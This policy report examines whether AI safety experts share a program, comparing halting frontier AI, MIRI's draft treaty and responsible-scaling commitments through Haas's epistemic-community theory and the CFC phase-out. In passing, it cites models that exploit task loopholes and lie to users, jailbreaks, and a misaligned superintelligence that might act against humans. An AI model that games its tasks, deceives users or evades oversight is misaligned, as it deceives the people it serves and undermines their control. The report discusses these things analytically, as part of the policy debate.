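# Pause, Responsible Scaling or National Lead: Do AI Safety Experts Share a Policy Program?

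## What it means for a group of experts to share a policy program

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Its members back three rival proposals. Some want a law or treaty that stops companies from developing the most capable systems until those systems meet stated safety conditions. Some would let development continue as long as developers have safeguards, fixed in advance, for each level of capability they reach. Others think the world will be safest if the United States and its democratic allies stay ahead of China in AI. A minister who asks the field what to do can therefore get three answers, each from people with good credentials. If these are versions of one program, a government can start on the common part now and argue about the rest later, but if they are separate programs, its choice of adviser is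 in effect a choice of policy.

A few terms recur in these arguments. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so a developer who releases an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, gives up control over how others use or alter it. Training takes compute, or computing power, mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and "frontier AI" includes the companies that build them. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

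In this report, "AI safety experts" means people who work on severe risks from advanced AI, including staff of the companies that build it. The report identifies executives and government officials by title wherever it discusses their views.

### Haas's four criteria

Political scientists have a term for expert groups that do manage to advise governments in roughly one voice: epistemic communities. The sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the phrase in 1968, according to Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, and Ernst Haas brought it into the study of international relations. The definition that stuck came from his son Peter. Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the introduction to a volume of case studies, described a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim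 to knowledge that bears on policy there. The members may come from different disciplines. They have four things in common:

1. Normative and principled beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs. Members draw these from their analysis of what produces the problems in their domain, and use them to work out how possible policies connect to the outcomes they want.
3. Notions of validity, meaning the group's own criteria for weighing and validating knowledge in its field.
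4. A common policy enterprise: "a set of common practices associated with a set of problems". Members direct their professional competence at these problems, presumably because they believe that human welfare will gain.

When a government faces a problem it does not understand, often after a shock, and cannot tell where its interests lie, it turns to specialists. They explain what causes what, rule out some options and propose others. If specialists in several countries hold the same beliefs, their governments may converge on similar policies even where no great power pushes them to.

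All this assumes that the experts agree. Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue more than technical merit does. Hall (1993) reaches much the same view in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, a study of British economic policy. When experts disagree, politicians must decide whom to regard as authoritative, and which side wins depends partly on its position inside institutions and the resources it can command. Agreement can also allow a long-stalled policy to go ahead. In Cross's example, scientists long disputed whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera, and states enacted their first international sanitary guidelines only after the scientists reached a consensus in the late 1890s.

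Haas writes that epistemic communities supply consensual knowledge but do not necessarily generate truth. AI safety experts could therefore share a policy program that is not a good one.

The four criteria also distinguish epistemic communities from professions and interest groups. Members of a profession often share methods and causal ideas, but they lack common normative commitments. Members of an interest group want the same thing but need not share causal beliefs. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. Economists as a whole therefore count as a profession, but a school of economists such as the Keynesians, who hold that governments should use spending and taxes to steady the economy, may be an epistemic community.

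Company staff can belong to such a group, although their employers' stake in the policy makes them seem an awkward fit. The standard case is the group of scientists who warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out ultraviolet light. Haas reports that atmospheric scientists on a company payroll stood by their findings even though these conflicted with their employer's immediate economic needs. The group also included government officials. A membership chart based on his work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists the State Department's John Negroponte and Richard Benedick alongside chemists such as Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland. Employment alone therefore doesn't disqualify anyone, but it is a reason to ask whether a person's view would change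 with new evidence or a new job.

AI safety has some of the institutions of an epistemic community. It has web forums, career advisers, forecasters, a research literature and prize competitions, from which newcomers learn values and a sense of what counts as a good argument. These bear on Haas's criteria of shared principled beliefs and shared notions of validity. They don't show whether the field has a common policy enterprise, because two people can read the same forum every day and want opposite laws.

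### Three readings of "common policy enterprise"

The wording of the fourth criterion is oddly mild, since people can share practices such as measuring, modelling or briefing ministers without wanting the same policy. Yet the phrase contains the word "policy", and most readers take it to mean that members have a particular goal.

According to a footnote, the volume's contributors considered stronger wording while preparing it. They discussed other traits of epistemic communities, including a "policy project" that draws on shared values and causal beliefs. Haas left these phrases out of the formal definition and offered them only to evoke further associations. This could be evidence that a project is not required, or that the people who developed the concept pictured one whenever they used it. Both inferences seem fair, and the footnote doesn't settle which is right.

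**Common practices.** On the weakest reading, members need only work on the same problems in similar ways, believing that the public will benefit. This reading is closest to the wording of Haas's formal definition. The end of his essay also supports it, saying that members of any knowledge-based group may share tests of validity and a policy enterprise, and that an epistemic community also shares principled and causal beliefs. If any knowledge-based group can have a policy enterprise, the requirement cannot be very demanding.

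But the rest of Haas's theory requires some agreement on policy. He describes these experts introducing policy alternatives, helping to select among them and building coalitions behind the choice, which they cannot do as a group if they want contrary things. He also says that their solidarity comes partly from shared aversions, including a reluctance to take up policy agendas outside the common enterprise. For some agendas to fall outside it, the enterprise must have some content of its own.

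On the middle reading, **common direction**, members want policy to move the same way and favour the same class of tools, but may differ on how much and how soon. The remark about Keynesians fits this reading, since Haas expects such a school to contribute systematically to a concrete set of projects informed by its views. The conclusion to the volume, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, fits too. Adler and Haas (1992) describe the communities there as helping to bring about the political selection of their shared goals, and people can share goals even if they would write different bills.

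The best case evidence for this reading comes from nuclear strategy. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the ideas of a group of American arms-control experts, and suggested that the group was really several factions with common ground against outside rivals. He thought the case raised the question of how much coherence an epistemic community needs. Since this group's ideas led to a treaty despite its divisions, the answer seems to be less than one might think.

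On the strongest reading, sharing a policy program means that all members back the same measures, with the same strictness and start date. The ozone experts come closest to this. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) credits them with helping to shape the "timing and stringency" of the rules, and people who agree in general often disagree about stringency. The introduction to the volume also says that experts in the ozone and whaling cases helped to identify specific policies. This is good evidence that the experts influenced the details of policy, but weaker evidence that they all wanted the same ones.

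Theory also gives the strongest reading some support. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, Sebenius (1992) analyzed the same groups in terms of negotiation and saw them as natural coalitions of "believers". He argues that they are mainly interested less in material gain than in growing until they can secure the adoption of "specific policy projects". Such a coalition needs a definite goal and, in negotiations, a text.

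But the same article explains why people on one side of an issue may never agree on a text. Suppose that agreements A and B would each leave two parties better off than a weaker agreement C, and that C is still better than no agreement. One party prefers A to B, and the other prefers B to A. Either can commit itself to settling for C unless the other gives way. Sebenius uses the example to argue against treating cooperation as a yes-or-no matter, since both parties want to cooperate but are in real conflict over the terms. In the same way, two camps of experts who prefer different versions of the same control could agree on nearly everything and still get only the weakest measure available.

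Cross argues that epistemic communities "do not simply exist or not exist" but vary in strength, and that the more cohesive ones probably have more influence. Cross proposes to measure cohesion by how members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, which professional norms they share and how much of a common culture they have. A group can be cohesive without scoring high on all four.

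This is useful, but those are measures of social ties, and a close-knit group can still be divided about policy. Cross expects strong ties to help members overcome disagreements on substance, so cohesion predicts a common program but does not show that one exists. If everyone in a field had met everyone else and they still disagreed, the theory would have trouble explaining it, or the disagreement might have a source that meetings do not address.

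On balance, the common-direction reading is the strongest. The common-practices reading matches the wording of the formal definition but cannot explain why governments would arrive at any particular policy. Requiring one agreed program roughly fits the ozone experts but would exclude the arms controllers.

### Aim, instrument and setting

"Direction" is still a loose word, since two people can always claim to share one if they describe their aim vaguely enough. Hall offers more precise terms, arguing that policymaking involves three variables: the overarching goals in a field, the instruments used to pursue them, and the precise settings of those instruments. In his example of poverty in old age, the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument might be an old-age pension, and the setting is the level of benefits.

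Hall built the scheme to describe how policy changes. Between 1970 and 1989, the British government constantly altered settings, such as the fiscal stance in a budget. Less often, it changed instruments while keeping its goals largely the same, as when it introduced a new system of monetary control in 1971 and "cash limits" on public spending in 1976. Once, it changed settings, instruments and goals together, when it replaced Keynesian economic management with monetarism, which put control of the money supply first. Hall calls these first-, second- and third-order changes.

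The same three levels can also be used to compare people at a single moment. Experts can agree on the aim (what policy is for), the instrument (which tool to use) and the setting (how strictly to use it and what should trigger it). The readings of Haas's fourth criterion correspond fairly neatly to these levels. Common practices require no agreement on policy beyond a general wish to do good. A common direction requires agreement on aim and instrument. One agreed program requires agreement on all three, with settings close enough that a single law could contain them.

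Some care is needed in using this.

An aim counts as shared only if an informed person could reject it. Preventing catastrophe doesn't meet this test, because everyone wants that. Agreement is informative when the aim is disputed, as with "No company should train a more powerful model until it can show that the model is safe." The ranking of aims also matters, which is why Hall speaks of a hierarchy of goals. Two governments may both want low inflation and low unemployment but disagree about which to choose when they can have only one.

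Experts who support the same policy instrument do not necessarily share an aim. When Mediterranean states set out to control pollution, several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with the ecologists who formed the epistemic community there. Haas notes that these scientists shared some of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns, but not their full set of beliefs. He treats such alliances as short-term and distinguishes them from membership in the community. They can still help get laws passed. A government that wants widely supported measures may not care why each group supports them, at least until circumstances change and the groups' different reasons lead them to support different measures.

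It can also be hard to tell an instrument from a setting. A total ban, for example, could be seen as a separate instrument or as a limit set at zero. A workable rule is to call something a new instrument if it requires the government to acquire a different legal power or measure a different thing. The case of CFCs illustrates this rule.

### The phase-out of CFCs at three levels

In June 1974 Molina and Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere, where it catalyses the destruction of ozone. Anyone who accepted this and cared about the consequences would aim to protect the ozone layer by cutting CFC emissions. But DuPont, the largest producer, at first refused to admit that there was a problem, according to *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, an online history. At that stage the company and the chemists disagreed about causes, so there was little point in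 comparing the rules they preferred.

Several instruments could serve the aim. One was a rule about products. Oregon banned spray cans that used CFCs, and the United States followed with a national ban in 1978. Another was a limit on how much of the gases a country consumed, whatever it used them for. The American position in the treaty talks of the following decade defined that quantity, as the notes to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* record:

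consumption = production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed

By the rule above, a ban on CFC spray cans and a limit on CFC consumption are different instruments. Inspectors can enforce the ban by checking store shelves, while enforcing the limit requires figures from factories and customs posts. The limit also covers CFCs in foam packaging as well as in aerosols. Someone who supported the ban but opposed the limit agreed with the ozone experts on little beyond the aim.

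The setting was the size and date of the cut, and positions on it kept changing. Governments concluded a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987. The following month Michael McElroy of Harvard, one of the scientists on the membership chart, told the US Senate that additional cuts were needed immediately. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency asked for a total ban in September 1988, twelve European nations agreed to one in March 1989, and ninety-three countries did so in June 1990. Because the quantity being controlled stayed the same while the permitted amount fell to zero, the ban was, by the rule above, a new setting on an existing instrument.

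Settings can greatly change what a policy achieves, so they shouldn't be left for officials to tidy up later. Computer models at the time projected 90 percent more damage to public health if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year than if they grew by 1.2 percent. If two experts had both wanted "a limit on growth", but one meant 2.5 percent and the other 1.2 percent, the projected damage under their limits would have differed by nearly a factor of two.

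A halt to frontier AI development can be described as a separate policy instrument or as the strictest form of a limit on training. The choice determines whether people who want a halt and people who want a slower pace disagree about which policy to use or only about how strict it should be. If both measures would need the same legal powers and the same knowledge of who is training what, they are more alike than their supporters usually suggest.

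### Too loose or too strict

The obvious objection is that the fourth criterion fails to pick out the right groups on any reading. A loose reading includes every profession, since doctors, engineers and economists all apply common practices to common problems and mostly believe that they do good, while a strict one excludes groups that the theory was built on. Critics have long found the framework imprecise here. Cross reports Claire Dunlop's complaint that it leaves unclear which of the four criteria matters most in explaining what these experts want.

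The way scholars have applied the term partly supports the critics. The 1992 volume covers seven groups. Haas calls five of them epistemic communities and the other two only "epistemic-like". The economists and officials who shaped the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War appear to be one of those two, but Cross, in a survey of the same volume two decades later, calls them an influential epistemic community without qualification.

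Comparing the cases with the readings shows where the complaint applies. The entries are judgements, and the one for Keynesians is based on the many ways people interpreted Keynes.

| Group | Common practices | Common direction | One agreed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone experts | Yes | Yes | Nearly, though the settings kept moving |
| American arms controllers | Yes | Yes, against outside rivals | Doubtful, given the factions |
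| Keynesian economists | Yes | Yes | No |
| Economists as a whole | Yes | No | No |

Even on a loose reading of "policy enterprise", the fourth criterion, Haas's definition still excludes professions, because their members lack common normative commitments. But the loose reading makes the fourth criterion redundant, since removing it from the definition would not change which groups qualify under the other three.

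The strict reading, which requires a group to agree on a single package of policies, has no similar fix. It would exclude the arms controllers, and even the ozone experts would stop qualifying once someone asked for a further cut. It would also contradict Haas's remark that members may go through intense internal debates and come out with a new consensus. Those debates are mainly about knowledge, but a group that revises its view of how fast ozone is disappearing will also revise its view of how fast to act.

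Only the common-direction reading separates the last row of the table from the other three, which is roughly where Haas wanted the line. Agreement on a contestable aim and on a class of instruments is therefore a reasonable standard for a common policy enterprise. Settings are worth recording separately, because experts who share aims and instruments but differ on settings can still give a government substantial guidance, provided it knows which choices they have left to it.

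A group that fails the standard as a whole may contain smaller groups that meet it. Economists as a whole do not share a policy enterprise, for example, but Keynesians may. Cross says that an epistemic community cannot consist of a whole profession, and that one profession may contain several communities with different goals that compete for influence. In AI safety, each of the three programs might therefore have its own epistemic community, even if the field as a whole does not form one.

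## The case for halting frontier AI development

People who want to halt frontier AI development aim to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, because they think that nobody knows how to build it safely and that the first failure could leave no chance to try again. They mostly have little objection to the AI products already on sale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has set out the argument and the policy in the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty and a commentary on each article.

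### The argument step by step

The argument starts with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. A modern model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can reliably tell from them why it made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point to faults that companies have tried hard to remove. Users can still word requests so that models give answers their developers wanted to block, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. They argue that if developers cannot fix these problems, they are not on track to solve the harder ones that more capable systems will bring. These faults are good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about how long it would take to develop better ones.

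The next step in the argument is that failure could be irreversible. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If misaligned, such a system might act against people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or might harm them as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Proponents of a halt argue that researchers could not learn from this disaster, as they do in other sciences, because nobody would survive it.

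Scher and colleagues think companies can't count on stopping just before they build a dangerous model, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Recursive self-improvement might also shorten the final stage of development to months or a few years. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train its successors, which takes far more intrusive monitoring.

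The last step in the argument is that the law has to bind everyone, because a developer who fears the outcome still has a reason to carry on if others will get there anyway. Elon Musk has given roughly that reason for taking part. MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries that wasn't enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else overtook the frontier.

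Supporters of a halt differ on how likely catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues quote that thesis, but they argue that even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would justify the treaty, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on far smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while most gave a lower chance.

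Even if one grants the 10 percent figure, a halt follows only if no less drastic measure would reduce the risk enough. The MIRI authors reply that a licensing authority or a joint international project would also lack a way to align superintelligence. They add that defences against new weapons may arrive too late, and that a plan to have early AI systems solve alignment works only if those systems are trustworthy or at least controllable. These are reasons to doubt the alternatives, but they do not show that the alternatives would fail, so people who accept every earlier step can still reject a halt.

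### Four public demands, from six months to forever

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted this demand in draft legislation.

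Yudkowsky answered in *Time* magazine that a six-month pause was far too short. He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He called for an international ban on large training runs.

By October 2025 the best-known demand had become a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories called for the prohibition to stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public was firmly in favour. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence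 For Now*, thezvi reports that 64 percent of respondents in the organisers' polling agreed with the statement and 5 percent preferred the status quo.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, announcing a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency.

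| Proposal | Scope | Duration | Who must join | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | All key actors | Mainly the passage of time |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Large training runs | Possibly thirty years or more | All countries | A solution to the safety problem |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | Open-ended | Everyone, by implication | Scientific consensus and public support |
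| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Large training runs and related research | Unlimited, potentially decades | All countries, led by the United States and China | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence; advanced AI | Permanent; temporary | The United States, then others by treaty | Nothing; federal safety rules |

In practice, a ban on superintelligence may be close to a ban on large training runs, because no inspector can tell in advance which run will produce superintelligence. Enforcement therefore requires a measurable proxy. The MIRI proposal uses the amount of computation, and its definitions treat any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Many people who signed the one-sentence statement of 2025 may not have had such a broad ban in mind.

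### How MIRI's draft treaty would work

The limits apply to the number of arithmetic steps in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers disclose code and data first, use only approved methods, and need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
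| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling is low enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August of that year, took about three times the permitted computation. Owners could keep running these models but not substantially retrain them. The treaty's technical body could also exempt work it judged safe, such as medical systems or self-driving cars.

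To make the ceiling enforceable, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, and move it to a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The authors chose this number partly because sixteen H100s working at a realistic pace perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which means they would reach the lower threshold in about a week but take two years to reach the upper one. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Factories could keep making chips as long as inspectors could track each one. The authors expect governments to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100, so a secret cluster of fifty H100s would break the rules but might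 be hard to find.

Limits on chips alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with sixteen chips could do it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish such research if the technical body classed it as prohibited. Officials would interview researchers, track where former specialists worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies together employed only about 5,000 technical staff, but they acknowledge that small groups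 working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. Any party could request an inspection of a suspected site, and if the Council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. Either founding member could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Under the draft, both countries could still use satellites and spies, and whistleblowers would be promised asylum, which partly makes up for this.

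Enforcement would begin with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If these failed or would take too long, any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it through cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the facility. That party would have to explain its action publicly, keep it proportionate and stop once the threat had gone, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. These rules would also apply to countries outside the treaty. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. The proposal cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, as a warning of how hard withdrawal is to police.

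The authors do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Their illustrative path begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The ban comes only at the fourth stage. But delay can increase the controls a treaty needs. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about what finished models were doing. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opened a September 2026 essay with concern about recursive self-improvement, "including at Anthropic". If that concern is right, a treaty signed now would need much closer control over how companies use the models they already have.

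### Who supports a halt

Support for a halt is broad but varies in strength. According to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, more than 50,000 people signed the 2025 statement, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind current AI, also signed. The signatories endorsed only one sentence, which is a much weaker commitment than supporting a treaty that allows air strikes.

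The best-known campaign groups are PauseAI, which wants an international pause on training the most powerful general systems, and ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence. Both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, as did the Future of Life Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The campaigners therefore have allies well outside AI research. But a teachers' union can want humans in charge for reasons unrelated to extinction, so its endorsement is poor evidence that it supports a halt.

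The most widely read recent statement came from an employee of a frontier company. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. The first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count.

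Coxon was more guarded about the remedy than about the danger. He wrote that a solution might require costly steps "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested. His resignation is therefore decent evidence of his sincerity and of what people inside the companies fear, but he did not claim to have witnessed a particular breach.

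The replies from Coxon's former colleagues matter more to whether safety experts share a program. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces a post in which Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he proposed pacing development without halting it. These people accept most of the case for a halt, including that alignment is unsolved, and still work at a company that trains frontier models. Mok cautions that estimates like Hubinger's are personal judgements, and that executives who call for restraint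 also have commercial and political interests.

The resignation, the most-read case for stopping, may have won new support in Congress for safety testing instead. If The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) is accurate, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune backed a bill to let regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose catastrophic risks.

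### Objections to the design

One objection is that such a halt is permanent by default. The draft treaty has unlimited duration, and its articles set no test for ending the ban. The drafters' commentary suggests that the conditions for ending it could include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. The drafters reply that they want the halt to last only as long as the danger does, and that the parties would review the treaty every three years. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but say nobody can know in advance that it would be enough.

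That answers the charge that they want a permanent ban, but the halt might still become permanent. The Council could loosen the limits only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep them in place after the other was satisfied. The suggested conditions also depend on experts agreeing, and it is disputed whether researchers could build the required record without more capable models to study.

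The concentration of power is harder to defend. A company in France that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, and France would have no vote on the rules. The Council is supposed to review every use of force, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues answer that those two countries would dominate any workable agreement. They also argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight. That may persuade someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, but anyone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting a new surveillance system now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

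The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, made a related objection after Anthropic raised the idea of a pause earlier that year. It argued that each state would have strong reasons to defect, that the others could not force a large state to comply, and that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The MIRI draft partly answers the point about defection, since members could keep buying and using AI chips while outsiders could not. Threats of sanctions and air strikes are credible against small states, but much less so against a nuclear power. The design therefore needs the United States and China to want the halt for their own sake, and MIRI wrote in 2025 that neither was yet worried enough to agree to one.

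A halt would also require people to give up some of the benefits of AI. The proposal lists this among its costs, along with losses to industry and the end of the American lead in AI. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing systems for particular jobs, such as finding drugs. This would preserve a lot of value, but not the discoveries that a more capable general model might have made, and that loss would grow with every year of the halt. If alignment turns out to be easy, the world will have given up a great deal for protection it did not need.

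### What the program fixes

Most supporters of a halt agree that nobody should build superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe. This counts as a shared aim because an informed person can reject it. The Sanders–Casar bill fits less neatly because it seeks a permanent ban on superintelligence rather than a delay.

Proponents of a halt want a legal ban on developing AI beyond some limit, eventually in every country. The 2023 letter first asked companies to stop voluntarily, but called for a government moratorium if they did not. Restricting research is a separate measure from restricting training runs because it requires a different legal power. Scher and colleagues consider research restrictions indispensable, but a person could sign the 2025 statement without accepting them.

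Advocates of a halt disagree on how long it should last, from six months to forever, and on what it should cover, from anything beyond GPT-4 to superintelligence alone. The MIRI draft has the most exact thresholds anyone in this camp has proposed, but even the draft describes them as guesses that need further study.

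## The case for scaling under if-then commitments

Supporters of conditional scaling want AI development to continue until tests reveal a danger that the developer cannot yet contain, while supporters of a halt want it to stop until someone shows that it is safe to continue. Companies usually call conditional scaling "responsible scaling", where "scaling" means making models more capable. It relies on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model can do some dangerous thing, the developer will have a given safeguard in place or hold back.

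The fullest early account is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic adopted the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul sixteen companies promised to write one.

### How a commitment works

A complete commitment has five steps:

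1. The developer names a capability that would be dangerous without better protection.
2. It sets a threshold, meaning the level of that capability at which present safeguards stop being enough.
3. It tests its models often enough to get a warning before they reach the threshold.
4. It specifies the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs.
5. If those safeguards aren't ready, it holds the model back and, where necessary, stops building more capable ones.

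METR also asks for accountability. Outsiders should be able to check that a developer kept its commitments, and the developer shouldn't change the policy hastily or secretly.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, explains one threshold step by step. His example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it. A capable enough model would make it available to anyone with access.

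His threshold is a model that gives a malicious user a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. He leaves the meaning of "catastrophic" open, but offers the 7 to 13 million excess deaths of the Covid-19 pandemic as one reference point.

In the ideal test, testers would give such people a laboratory and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert answer the volunteers' questions by chat, then use the exchanges to see where novices get stuck and to write quick automated questions. The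 cheapest method, and the most common in 2024, is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology.

Inexpensive tests, such as quizzes, are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. A model that fails an exam much easier than advising a weapon-builder is unlikely to manage the advice, but a model that passes may still be useless in a laboratory. Quizzes therefore stop being reassuring as models improve, which is when developers most need to know what the models can do. Testers also have to draw out a model's best performance, because different prompts or extra tools may reveal abilities that the first attempt missed. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when a model seems near the threshold.

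Karnofsky's example requires two safeguards. First, determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, even with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's restrictions. A separate team tests this by trying to get the advice itself. Second, terrorists must be highly unlikely to steal the model's weights, since anyone who has them can train the refusals away. A developer that lacks either safeguard should not release the model or even store it, which Karnofsky thinks probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. The same reasoning would rule out publishing the weights, though he thinks the benefits of open models should be considered separately.

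Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, puts a version of this into practice. Its lower weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of weapon. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and controls against theft. The higher threshold covers new weapons. A model would reach it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need.

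The commitments have produced real work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a January 2027 deadline for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October with an automated system, which it compared against bounty programs run from April to September. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal was specific and the company had acknowledged beforehand that it might fail.

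### Why its authors preferred it to a pause

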